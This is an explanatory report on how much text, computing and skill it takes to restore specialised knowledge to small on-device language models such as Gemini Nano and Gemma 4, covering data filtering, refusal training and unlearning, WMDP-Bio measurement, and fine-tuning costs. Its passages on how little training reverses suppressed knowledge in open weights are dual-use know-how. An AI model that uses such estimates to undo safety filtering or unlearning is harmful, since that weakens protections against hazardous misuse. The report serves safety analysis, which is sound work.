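# Restoring Specialised Knowledge to Small Device Models: The Data, Computing and Skill It Takes

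## What does a device model lack, and what would restoring it mean?

A device model is a language model small enough to run on a phone or a laptop, or inside a web browser, without using a company's servers. Like any language model, it takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Device models have roughly one to eight billion parameters, while the largest models that run in data centres have hundreds of billions or more. Device models do modest everyday tasks, such as summarising messages, suggesting replies, proofreading and warning of scams.

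Google's device models are called Gemini Nano. *Gemma 4* (McCullough, 2026) reported that Nano was available on over 140 million devices as of April 2026, before any customer had the current generation, Gemini Nano 4. Nano 4 arrived in July on three Samsung foldable phones (Gangwar, 2026, *Gemini Nano 4 is finally here with Samsung's latest foldables*). By late August, Google listed seven phones with Nano 4 (Li, 2026, *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*).

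The browser probably spreads these models further than phones do. Chen and Iyengar (2025), in *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*, call Chrome the widest-reaching deployment of Nano and cite "hundreds of millions of devices" across Chrome, Chromebooks and Google's watches. This is Google's own figure, and it describes reach rather than the number of copies installed. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser downloads the model only when a feature first needs it and the hardware is good enough, and deletes it when disk space runs low. The file takes up about 4 gigabytes, and PhoneArena's *Chrome is silently reserving 4GB on your device for no apparent reason* complains that Chrome downloads it without asking permission.

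Nano's size is hard to state precisely. Chrome's versions have about 2 or 4 billion parameters. Nano 4 derives from two openly published Google models, Gemma 4 E2B and E4B. The primer *Gemma 4* gives E2B 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, or 5.1 billion with embeddings, and E4B 4.5 billion, or 8 billion with embeddings. Google DeepMind's model card explains that the counts differ because each layer has its own table with an entry for every token. The model only looks up entries in these tables, so they take storage but little computing. File sizes vary too. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone* gives 1.3 and 2.5 gigabytes after quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits), while Android Authority's *I tested Google's upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) gives 4.2 and 5.9. The lower figures work out at about four and a half bits per effective parameter, so they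 may leave out the lookup tables.

Apple ships a 3-billion-parameter model, AFM 3 Core, and a larger one, AFM 3 Core Advanced, for its more capable hardware. The larger model only partly fits the definition of a device model. It keeps 20 billion parameters in the device's flash storage but activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. It therefore needs about as much computation as other device models, but it may have room for many more facts.

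We assume that a determined owner can obtain the weights stored on their own device. With Gemma 4 anyone can, since Google publishes the weights under a licence that permits changes. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company running a model on its own servers can monitor what people ask and block some of the answers. The company can also withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a copy that someone else holds. Any remaining protection depends on what knowledge the weights contain or lack, and on how hard that is to change.

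### How training gives a model its knowledge

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model picks up facts as a by-product, because a model that predicts well after "the capital of Mongolia is" has in some sense stored the answer. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, pretrained research models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and they describe these models as not competitive with the best of that size.

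Developers then train the finished model further so that it follows instructions and answers questions. Apple, for example, combines supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which answers that score well become more likely. Fine-tuning in the broad sense covers any further training of a finished model, and a small set of examples is often enough. Continued pretraining, the kind closest to the original process, resumes next-token prediction on text from one field, such as a country's court rulings or medical textbooks.

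Further training can change every weight in the model, or it can leave the original weights alone and train a small set of added ones, an adapter. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model's layers consist largely of big matrices, that is, tables of numbers. Where full fine-tuning would adjust every entry of a matrix $W$, LoRA learns two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ whose product has the same shape as $W$, and the model computes with

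$$W + BA$$

in place of $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. With thin matrices 16 entries wide, LoRA adjusts 131,072, which is less than 1% of that.

Adapters are already routine on devices. Chrome's proofreading feature downloads one alongside the base model. Chen and Iyengar explain that a device has no room for a separate multi-billion-parameter model for every feature, so the features share one model and each adds its own small adapter. Chang, Huang and Yan (2025), in *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs*, describe the same practice on Android, where Google tests each feature on a new version of Nano and then decides whether it needs an adapter. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained with, so Google has to issue new ones with every new base model. These adapters all teach the model how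 to do a task, such as proofreading, so they are weak evidence that such a small addition could hold a large body of facts.

### Three reasons for a gap

Suppose a lawyer asks the model on her phone about the tenancy law of a small country and gets a fluent but wrong answer. She can learn very little from the error alone about why the model lacks the knowledge.

The developer may have filtered the training data, removing the relevant text before pretraining so that the model never saw it. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology with possible weapons uses. From the main pretraining data, they dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a keyword list, which came to 8.42% of the documents. For the last stage of training, which used more carefully selected text, they also tried a filter that removed less. A small classifier scored the flagged documents, and they kept those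 that scored below a threshold. The keyword list on its own must have removed a fair amount of harmless biology, but they observed no loss on tests of unrelated abilities. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that went into training the model.

The model may instead have learned the subject before the developer suppressed it. The mildest form of suppression is training the model to refuse certain questions. Unlearning goes further and targets the knowledge itself. One such method, circuit breaking, trains adapters to change the model's internal activity on the unwanted topic while leaving its activity on other topics unchanged. It is doubtful that this erases anything. Jain and colleagues (2023), whom O'Brien and colleagues quote at the start of their paper, hold that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

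The third reason is the model's size rather than safety. A small model has a limited number of weights, and training uses them for what helps most in predicting the text: grammar, common facts and frequent patterns of reasoning. The tenancy law of a small country may appear on only a few hundred of the billions of pages in the training text, so the model retains almost none of it. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence gets a second shot with help from Google and Nvidia* (2026) reports that Apple uses a separate "World Knowledge Service" for knowledge of the world, which suggests that device makers don't rely on their small models for facts. This is only a hint, since any assistant needs an outside source for current news, whatever the size of its model.

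The work needed to restore the knowledge should depend on which of these causes applies. If the developer suppressed the tenancy law, the facts are still in the weights in some form, and further training only has to undo the suppression. The amount of training doesn't obviously grow with the number of suppressed facts, and it may not even require text about tenancy law. Published relearning studies mostly support this, with suppressed knowledge returning after little training. If the developer filtered the law out, the model has to learn every statute and ruling from new text, so the work should grow with the amount of law to be added. Someone also has to find the texts. Even so, training doesn't start from nothing, because the filtered model can already handle legal English and the concept of a lease.

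What it takes to restore knowledge that a small model failed to retain depends on why it failed. The facts may have appeared too rarely in its training data, in which case it needs many more passes over the same text, much as a filtered model would. Or the model may have no spare capacity, so that new facts may displace old ones and more text won't improve it beyond a certain level. "Restoring" is a slightly odd word for this, because there is no earlier state to return to. A filtered research model has an unfiltered twin of the same size, and restoration is complete when the two perform alike. The model on the lawyer's phone has no such twin, so the nearest substitute is a larger model, which it might never match.

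An outsider usually can't tell which explanation applies to a commercial device model, and several may apply at once. When O'Brien and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, some leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filter worked.

### Measuring what a model knows

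Corpus loss is the simplest measure. Take text from the domain that the model has not trained on, run it through the model and record the probability $p$ that the model gave to each token that came next. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$ the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

A lower corpus loss means the model predicts the text better. At a loss of 2.0, the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens; at 1.8, the number is 6.0. Corpus loss needs no exam questions and detects small improvements. Its weakness is that much of any text is not fact. After training on a thousand leases, a model will predict "hereinafter" better, which will lower its loss whether or not it has learned how much notice a landlord must give.

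Multiple-choice accuracy comes closer to measuring factual knowledge. The prompt contains a question and its possible answers, usually four, and the score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. With four options, random guessing scores about 25%.

The most important multiple-choice test in this field is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a public benchmark called Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Subject experts wrote its questions to test proxy knowledge, meaning facts that are closely related to a hazardous field but harmless in themselves. One sample question is about which viral vector, a standard tool of gene therapy, efficiently carries genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. The premise is that a model that doesn't know such facts is unlikely to know the dangerous ones, but a high score shows little more than familiarity with related biology. O'Brien and colleagues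 say that WMDP-Bio does not directly measure the ability to cause biological harm, which may require other skills, such as interpreting images or using tools.

Even for that purpose, the raw score can mislead. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. Their own pretrained models reached only 50% on this public test, four percentage points higher. To correct for this, they first discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

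Their other remedy was to score each answer without showing the model the other options. The researchers gave the model the question and one candidate answer, then recorded the probability it assigned to that answer, correcting for length so that long answers weren't penalised. They repeated this for each candidate and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. Because the model can't compare the options, most test-taking tricks stop working. The researchers removed questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, which left 1,076. The filtered models scored at about chance on this harder test.

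In a failed experiment from the same paper, the team trained models on biology text that they had deliberately made wrong, hoping to bury the real knowledge deeper. The filtered models' scores on proxy knowledge often went up instead. False statements can't teach true facts, and the researchers suspect that any biology text, accurate or not, made the models better at exploiting regularities in the tests. So when a score rises after further training, some of the gain may come from familiarity with the subject's vocabulary, and a study that reports only ordinary multiple-choice accuracy will tend to make restoration look easier than it is.

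Restoring a device model's knowledge means training it further until it does as well on these measures as an unfiltered, unsuppressed model of the same size would. Retrieval, which places the relevant text in the prompt, is not restoration because it leaves the weights unchanged. How much text, computing and skill does restoration take for each of the three kinds of gap? Does it take so little, or is it so easy to do without, that what the model knew when it shipped hardly matters?

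## How does further training put facts into a small model?

Suppose regulators approve a drug after a device model's training has ended, so the drug's name never appeared in the training data. The label gives a half-life of nine hours. One pass of continued pretraining over the label makes "nine" slightly more probable after the words "has a half-life of". The same pass also adjusts the weights to predict every other word in the text, including the many that give no fact about the drug, such as those in "ask your doctor before". Training on the next document then shifts the weights in some other direction.

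A model learns little from reading a fact once. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) says a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of each fact. Repetition also matters in ordinary text. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia and recorded where every person, place and thing came up. The models correctly answered 7.4% of a public set of factual questions overall, but 66% of those whose subject and answer had often appeared together in the training text.

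### Why the wording has to vary

A model can recite a sentence perfectly and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They wrote one six-sentence biography per person and trained a small model from scratch until it could reproduce the biographies almost without error. After they fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, it correctly answered only 9.7% of questions about the other half. A larger model trained on 1,350 passes through the biographies also failed. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

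To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read the attributes off the model's internal activity at various points in a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier could hardly ever identify the employer until the word just before it. The model had learned something like "the person born on this date, who studied this subject at that university, works here", so the name alone was not enough to retrieve the employer. With five shuffled versions of each biography, the classifiers could read all six attributes almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared. Shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them. Five rewordings without shuffling gave 41%, while five shuffles of the same sentences gave 70%.

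Drug labels look like poor training text because they all follow much the same order of headings. A device model has an advantage, since its earlier training covered famous people and common medicines in many different wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied biographies for some people also made the facts about everyone else easier to recall. Mixing question-and-answer pairs into the training text from the beginning helped too, giving 86.6% accuracy even with a single biography per person. Still, they report that another group confirmed their results on a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model, so earlier training doesn't remove the need for variety. Gottesman and colleagues found that models trained on real text learned facts better when the text named its subject instead of using "the team" or "he".

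A model that can recall single facts can't necessarily combine them. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) gave each invented person a friend. Their models answered single questions with 97% accuracy but scored about 1% when asked for the birthday of someone's friend. A model with the same weakness might know which enzyme breaks down a drug and which foods block that enzyme, and still miss the interaction between those foods and the drug. The weakness matters less in practice than the 1% suggests, because the researchers required the answer in one step. Letting a model write down the intermediate fact first is a known workaround.

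### New facts, half-known facts and forgotten ones

Training teaches a fact faster when the model already has some trace of it. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S each factual question 170 times with varying prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. Its performance on other questions peaked after five to ten passes through the training data, when it had fitted most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Fitting everything took up to 50 passes.

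One of the researchers' half-known facts is the capital of Toledo District in Belize. The model sometimes correctly answered Punta Gorda and sometimes answered Belmopan. For a fact like this, training only has to make an already likely answer more likely than its rival. For an unknown fact, it has to form the link between the name and the answer from nothing. This explanation is plausible, though the experiment did not prove it, and it fits the researchers' view that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it already has.

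Training on the unknown facts made the model worse at questions it could already answer. In a run with only unknown facts, the model at its best point correctly answered 95.6% of the questions that it had reliably got right before fine-tuning. After 50 passes through the data, it answered 55.8%. Across all the mixtures, each unknown fact that the model fitted lowered its accuracy on other questions by about as much as each known fact raised it. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to give answers that have no basis in what it knows. They tested one model, on short questions and answers, so the result is a warning against adding facts through a question list, but it is weaker evidence about continued pretraining on varied prose.

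Further training can also erode old knowledge, because old and new facts share the same weights. A training run on drug labels rewards the model only for predicting drug labels. If an adjustment that improves its recall of half-lives damages its recall of Mongolia's capital, nothing in the data corrects the error. The usual remedy, called replay, is to mix in general text like that used in pretraining. With some general text in every batch, a change that makes the model worse at predicting such text raises the loss, and training corrects it.

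Further training can fail even with replay. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a collection of only 1.3 million tokens and tuned both the number of passes and the share of general text. The model still ended up worse at answering questions about the collection than it was before the training. They suspect that many passes over so little text harmed its general English, and that it learned little from seeing each fact worded only one way.

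### How many facts fit

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, a later part of the same series, measured how many facts a model can hold. Invented people are useful here because their information content is known exactly. Each person had one of 2 pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, all drawn at random. Apart from the name, a biography therefore carries

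$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits},$$

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. After training a model with $P$ parameters on $N$ people, the researchers measured how uncertain it still was about each person. If that uncertainty averages $u$ bits, the model stores roughly

$$\frac{N\,(47.6-u)}{P}$$

bits per parameter, plus a smaller amount for the names.

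The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, regardless of their depth or width, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one statement of a fact in any wording, so a single pass over a large corpus can contain thousands of exposures to a common fact and none to a rare one.

Suppose we have a 3-billion-parameter model and a drug reference with one million facts, where each fact contains 50 bits and takes 20 tokens to state. The reference then holds 50 million bits in all.

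| | 100 exposures | 1,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the model | 3 billion bits | 6 billion bits |
| Share the drug facts need | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Training tokens | 2 billion | 20 billion |

Filling the model at 100 exposures per fact would take 60 million such facts and 120 billion tokens of training text. Anyone adding a drug reference will run short of varied text, or of money to train on it, long before they fill the model.

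The inputs to this estimate are rough. Fifty bits is a lot for a 20-token sentence, since the whole six-sentence biography carries slightly less and takes about 70 tokens. A single choice among 300 universities carries about 8 bits. If each drug entry holds 50 bits and needs 70 tokens, 100 exposures take 7 billion tokens instead of 2 billion. If each holds 8 bits, the million facts take up under 0.3% of the model's capacity. Either correction strengthens the conclusion that repetition is a tighter limit than capacity.

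Model design and compression reduce the room for facts, but not by enough to matter here. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the Llama and Mistral designs store about 1.3 times less than the older GPT-2 design at 100 exposures. Compressing finished models to 4 bits per weight, close to what phones use, cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. At that capacity, the drug facts would need 2.4% of the model. They used one particular tool to compress the models after training, and suggest that allowing for compression during training may avoid much of the loss. Models that use only some of their weights at a time lost little capacity. A design with 32 alternative blocks per layer used 8.8% of its parameters for each token but stored only 1.3 times less overall. That supports the guess that Apple's larger model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has room for many more facts than its speed suggests.

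The weakest assumption is that the model starts empty. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models from scratch, only on biographies, and most had fewer than half a billion parameters. A shipped model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text. *How much can language models memorize?* gives a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter, but it counts any memorised detail of the training data, not only facts that a question can bring out. In its experiments, models memorised until they were full, then memorised less and began to generalise. If a device model is already full, the drug facts must displace something. Losing 2% of its other contents would matter little to a pharmacist if those contents were trivial.

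Real data also has patterns that invented data with random attributes lacks. Drugs of one family, for example, share name endings, uses and side effects, so a model that knows the family needs fewer bits for each new member. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which 7-billion-parameter models took up facts much more effectively than 1-billion-parameter ones. The smallest device models may therefore need more than 100 exposures. The capacity estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion, but any error in the number of exposures directly changes the estimated training cost.

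Replay increases the amount of training text. If half of the text is general, 2 billion tokens become 4 billion. The general text may also slow the learning of the new facts. In another experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, seven-eighths of the training text was filler describing random people, who almost never appeared twice. After 100 exposures to the useful facts, the model stored 20 times less useful material than a model given the same 100 exposures without filler. After 1,000 exposures, it stored only 1.3 times less than that second model. Putting a marker at the start of every useful passage, much as a web page carries its site's name, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. Filler that repeated the same few facts did no harm. Replay text that mostly restates common knowledge should behave more like this repetitive filler, though Allen-Zhu and Li did not test replay on a finished model.

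### Adapters or the whole model

An adapter can be very small when the model already has the ability it needs. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes, including any training data or added weights, could adapt a pretrained model to do well at some of the tasks they tested, which were school mathematics, translation and following instructions. A million drug facts at 50 bits each come to about 6 megabytes, roughly 40 times as much, and the model has not already learned them in pretraining.

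At 1 bit per parameter, an adapter would need about 50 million parameters to hold about 50 million bits of facts. That is 1.7% of the size of a 3-billion-parameter model, and a LoRA adapter can be that large. But this estimate depends on an adapter storing facts as densely as ordinary weights do, and Allen-Zhu and Li measured capacity only in models they trained in full.

Tests of adapters on new facts give mixed results. *SCIENCEMETER* (2025) tested ways to update models of 8 and 32 billion parameters with the abstracts of recent computer-science papers, using adapters for all training. Averaged over models and tasks, the best methods acquired 71.7% of the new claims and preserved 85.9% of the old ones. Some methods also put the abstract in the prompt, so adapters alone achieved at most these figures. The models saw each abstract only once in training, with no reworded versions, so low exposure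 may explain the shortfall as well as the use of adapters does. The smaller model depended more on training, while the larger one did better when it had the text in its prompt.

Karmim and colleagues compared adapters with full fine-tuning, though on two-step questions and a model of 124 million parameters. Adapters of several widths brought no improvement. With full fine-tuning, the model fit the questions about the people covered in training but forgot facts about the others. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, whose title describes the same trade-off. Another practical advantage of an adapter is that its owner can remove it to get the original model back.

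Neither adapters nor full fine-tuning can make up for poor training text. When Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned models trained on only one biography per person, both methods failed to get the models to produce the facts. An adapter is probably enough for a few thousand facts, or for facts the model has partly learned. Full training with replay seems safer for a whole drug reference, but no experiment covered here compares the two on the same large body of new facts.

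### Rewriting a small corpus

Few specialised fields have hundreds of differently worded statements of every fact, but software can produce them. Yang and colleagues began with 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens, on subjects from science fiction to dentistry. They had GPT-4 list the people, places and concepts in each text, then write a short piece on how each pair and each group of three were related in that text. The number of pieces grows fast, since 30 concepts make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. The result was 455 million tokens, 350 times the original.

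Two passes over this enlarged corpus, with general text mixed in, raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions about the articles from 39.5% to 56.2%. The model answered without access to the articles. Giving the original model the relevant passages in its prompt raised its accuracy to 60.4%, so training achieved about 80% of the gain from retrieval. Over the two passes, the model trained on about 700 tokens for each token in the source articles, which falls within the 100 to 1,000 exposures of the biography experiments.

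Plain paraphrase worked much less well. Yang and colleagues stopped at 38 million tokens of it because accuracy was rising too slowly. Their explanation is that the pair-by-pair method spells out connections that the original only implies. If one chapter links A to B and another links B to C, a piece about A and C states the missing link. They model the share of relations that the trained model knows as

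$$p + C\Big(1-\sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\Big),$$

where $p$ is the share that the source states outright, $C$ governs how much more a reader could deduce by chaining those statements, and $t$ is the amount of rewritten text. Some relations turn up in the rewriting more readily than others: a proportion $\mu(k)$ of them each have a chance $a_k$ of appearing in the next piece. The easy ones arrive early and the rare ones late, so accuracy climbs quickly, then slowly, then levels off. In the experiment it was still climbing at 455 million tokens, by about the same amount for each doubling of the text. Rewriting can never supply a fact that the source neither states nor implies.

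It's less clear how good the rewriting model has to be. GPT-4 could answer 51.3% of the questions without seeing the articles, so some of the gain may come from its own knowledge or reasoning. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that a small model is enough, since it only has to reword and reorder the text it is given. Their later experiments suggest that rewriting doesn't use up the capacity of the model being trained. When Llama 2 wrote 40 versions of each biography, capacity stayed near 2 bits per parameter, slightly lower because Llama 2 had added irrelevant details.

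Later work has done more to show the limits of rewriting than to confirm Yang's result. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents the same experiment on the same articles, so it isn't an independent replication. Karmim and colleagues tested whether training a model on text that connects facts about some people teaches it to connect facts about others. Text that linked people to their friends raised accuracy on two-step questions to as much as 76% for the people it covered. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at about 1%, and in one version the model's recall of single facts about them dropped to 40%, probably because the added text had crowded out their biographies. For the drug reference, this suggests that the rewritten text has to state each interaction that the model should be able to give in one step.

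## How much text and computing does it take?

The earlier estimate, based on experiments with invented biographies, is that teaching a 3-billion-parameter model a drug reference of one million facts takes between 2 and 20 billion tokens. The best evidence for real text comes from *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, trained eight models on German medical text and tested each one at 18 points during training.

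The models come from Qwen, a family of openly published models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Four are from the Qwen2.5 generation, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and four are from Qwen3, with 0.6 to 8 billion. All could already follow instructions, like the model on a phone. The corpus held 7.3 million web documents, or 9.5 billion tokens, and each model trained on it once. Even a single pass repeats common medical facts many times. The German corpus is tiny by the standards of pretraining. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, note that developers train many of the best models, even small ones, on 4 to 30 trillion tokens. The German corpus is at most a quarter of 1% of that.

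Next-token training on web pages tends to weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. To counter this, the researchers merged each trained model with its original, blending the two sets of weights layer by layer without further training. Merging can help a lot. For example, Qwen3 4B's score on German maths word problems fell from 71% to 58% after the medical training, then rose to 72% after merging. All of the study's main results are for merged models.

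The researchers measured knowledge with German multiple-choice questions on anatomy, clinical knowledge and college medicine, plus a set of medical exam questions. Accuracy rose quickly and then flattened, so they fitted a curve to each model's results:

$$y(x) = y_0 + (A-y_0)\left(1-e^{-x/\tau}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the number of tokens seen, $y_0$ is the starting accuracy, $A$ is the level at which the curve flattens, and $\tau$ sets how fast it gets there. A model reaches 90% of its eventual gain at $x = \tau \ln 10$, which had a median of 3.5 billion tokens across models. Another 3.5 billion tokens would add 90% of the remaining gain, so a model at the median would reach 99% of its eventual gain after 7 billion.

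This number measures how soon a model learned most of what it would learn from this corpus, which may be far less than a doctor knows. A model could reach its 90% point very quickly on a poor corpus because the corpus contains so little to learn.

The median also leaves out two of the eight models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 1.7B, because their accuracy changed little relative to the noise between tests. So 3.5 billion tokens is typical only of the models that clearly learned something. Even for those models, the estimates are imprecise. Qwen3 0.6B needed 6.3 billion tokens, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.8 to 13.7 billion. The larger Qwen3 models needed fewer, with 4.4 billion for the 4B model and 2.6 billion for the 8B. That would fit the earlier evidence that very small models learn facts less effectively, but one of the smaller Qwen2.5 models levelled off unusually early, so the pattern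 may not be general.

### Sounding expert before knowing more

Doll and colleagues also tested how good the models' written answers seemed. They gave each model 216 medical requests and had another language model, GPT-5-mini, compare its replies with the original model's. The resulting preference score reached 90% of its gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, about half as many as multiple-choice knowledge took.

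To find out what the judge was rewarding, the researchers had it score the same replies separately on helpfulness, clarity, engagement, depth and factuality. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement stopped improving early. Factuality kept rising until the end of training and closely followed the multiple-choice results. They then checked the pattern without a judge by comparing how often each token appeared in the trained model's replies and in the original's. Most of the change in token frequencies happened within the first 2 billion training tokens.

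A likely reason is that nearly every medical page gives practice in medical vocabulary and phrasing, while any particular fact appears on only a few pages. Almost every batch of training text therefore improves the model's style, but only an occasional batch helps it learn a given fact.

The evidence for this lag is only suggestive. The preference score levelled off first in five of the six models for which the researchers could compare the two measures. With so few models, chance alone would produce a pattern this consistent about 6% of the time (p = 0.06), just above the usual cut-off of 5%. Only two of the models show a clear difference individually. The judge's ratings are also weak evidence of medical accuracy, and no doctors rated the replies.

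The lag may also be less dramatic than it sounds. If a model follows the fitted curve with a 90% point of 3.5 billion tokens, then after 1.7 billion it has already made

$$1 - 10^{-1.7/3.5} \approx 67\%$$

of its eventual gain in knowledge. At that stage it has most of the style and two-thirds of the new facts, so it isn't simply bluffing. Still, anyone who judged the training by chatting with the model would probably stop too early, and a demonstration in which a retrained model gives fluent, professional answers is poor evidence that it has regained a field.

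### What the computing costs

The amount of computing depends mainly on the size of the model and the length of the text. For each token, the computer multiplies nearly every weight by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, and this takes about four more. For $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, the total number of operations is therefore roughly

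$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, use this rule but leave the embeddings out of $N$, since these take little computing.

The rule comes close to the totals that Doll and colleagues report. For the 3B model and the full corpus, it gives

$$6 \times (3\times10^{9}) \times (9.5\times10^{9}) \approx 1.7\times10^{20},$$

against a reported $1.57\times10^{20}$. Qwen2.5 7B actually has 7.62 billion parameters, so the rule gives $4.3\times10^{20}$, against a reported $4.0\times10^{20}$. Both estimates are about 9% too high. For the 0.5B model the excess is 40%, which makes sense if embeddings are the cause, since they take up a larger share of a small model. For Google's Gemma 4 models, the count of "effective" parameters is therefore the better guide to what training costs.

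This agreement is a weaker check than it looks, because the researchers also calculated their totals, probably with much the same rule. The hours they report are better evidence. The 3B model took 15.7 hours on eight H100s, which are widely rented Nvidia data-centre chips, or about 126 H100-hours. The 7B model took 251 H100-hours. It needed two and a half times as many operations but only twice as many hours, because the larger model used the chips more efficiently.

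Other hardware can be much slower. The team trained the Qwen3 models on AMD's MI250X chips, and the 8B model took about 1,960 chip-hours. That is nearly eight times as many as the 7B model took on H100s, for only 7% more operations.

If the 3B run had stopped at 3.5 billion tokens, it would have taken

$$126 \times \frac{3.5}{9.5} \approx 46 \text{ H100-hours}.$$

In mid-October 2026, an H100 rented for 2.74 dollars an hour according to an index of actual rentals, while the median advertised price was 3.53 dollars (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The shortened run costs 127 dollars at the index price and 163 dollars at the advertised price. It would cost 208 dollars at the cloud company Nebius, which raised its hourly rate from 3.85 to 4.50 dollars in October (Asianet Newsable, *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*).

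The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that H100 rents had risen 35% since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. They rose again in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Even if rents doubled, the run would still cost less than a cheap laptop.

At the same speeds, the 3B model takes about 13 H100-hours per billion tokens, which costs about 36 dollars at 2.74 dollars an hour. The 7B model takes about twice that.

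| Training text | Tokens | Cost for a 3B model (US dollars) | Cost for a 7B model (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug reference, 100 exposures per fact | 2 billion | 73 | 145 |
| German medicine, to 90% of the gain | 3.5 billion | 127 | 253 |
| German medicine, full corpus | 9.5 billion | 344 | 687 |
| Drug reference, 1,000 exposures per fact | 20 billion | 725 | 1,450 |

Replay would double the computing needed for the drug reference if half of the training text were general. The German runs used no replay and relied on merging instead.

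The table covers one successful run and leaves out the several failures that are likely on a first attempt. It also leaves out the classifier that selected the German corpus, which took about 400 GPU-hours to run, more than either training run. However, the 46-hour figure may be slightly too high. Training programs usually make progressively smaller adjustments towards the end of a planned run, and this final stage tends to improve the model. A model saved 3.5 billion tokens into a 9.5-billion-token run has not been through that stage, so a run planned for 3.5 billion tokens might do better than the study's results at that point suggest. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *EvoLM* by training a separate model to completion for each amount of text.

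### How little the models gained

*Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, shows most clearly what such training achieves. The team trained Qwen2.5 7B on the same corpus, but for two passes instead of one, and compared it with Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model with no extra medical training. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

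| German test | Qwen 7B before | Qwen 7B after | Untrained 24B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 54.1 | 65.2 | 66.7 |
| Clinical knowledge | 69.1 | 75.9 | 78.9 |
| College medicine | 63.0 | 65.9 | 73.4 |
| Medical exam questions | 50.2 | 54.2 | 68.8 |
| Average | 59.1 | 65.3 | 71.9 |

Two passes over 9.5 billion tokens raised the average by about six points, closing roughly half the gap to the larger model. At the H100 speeds and prices above, that would cost about $1,370.

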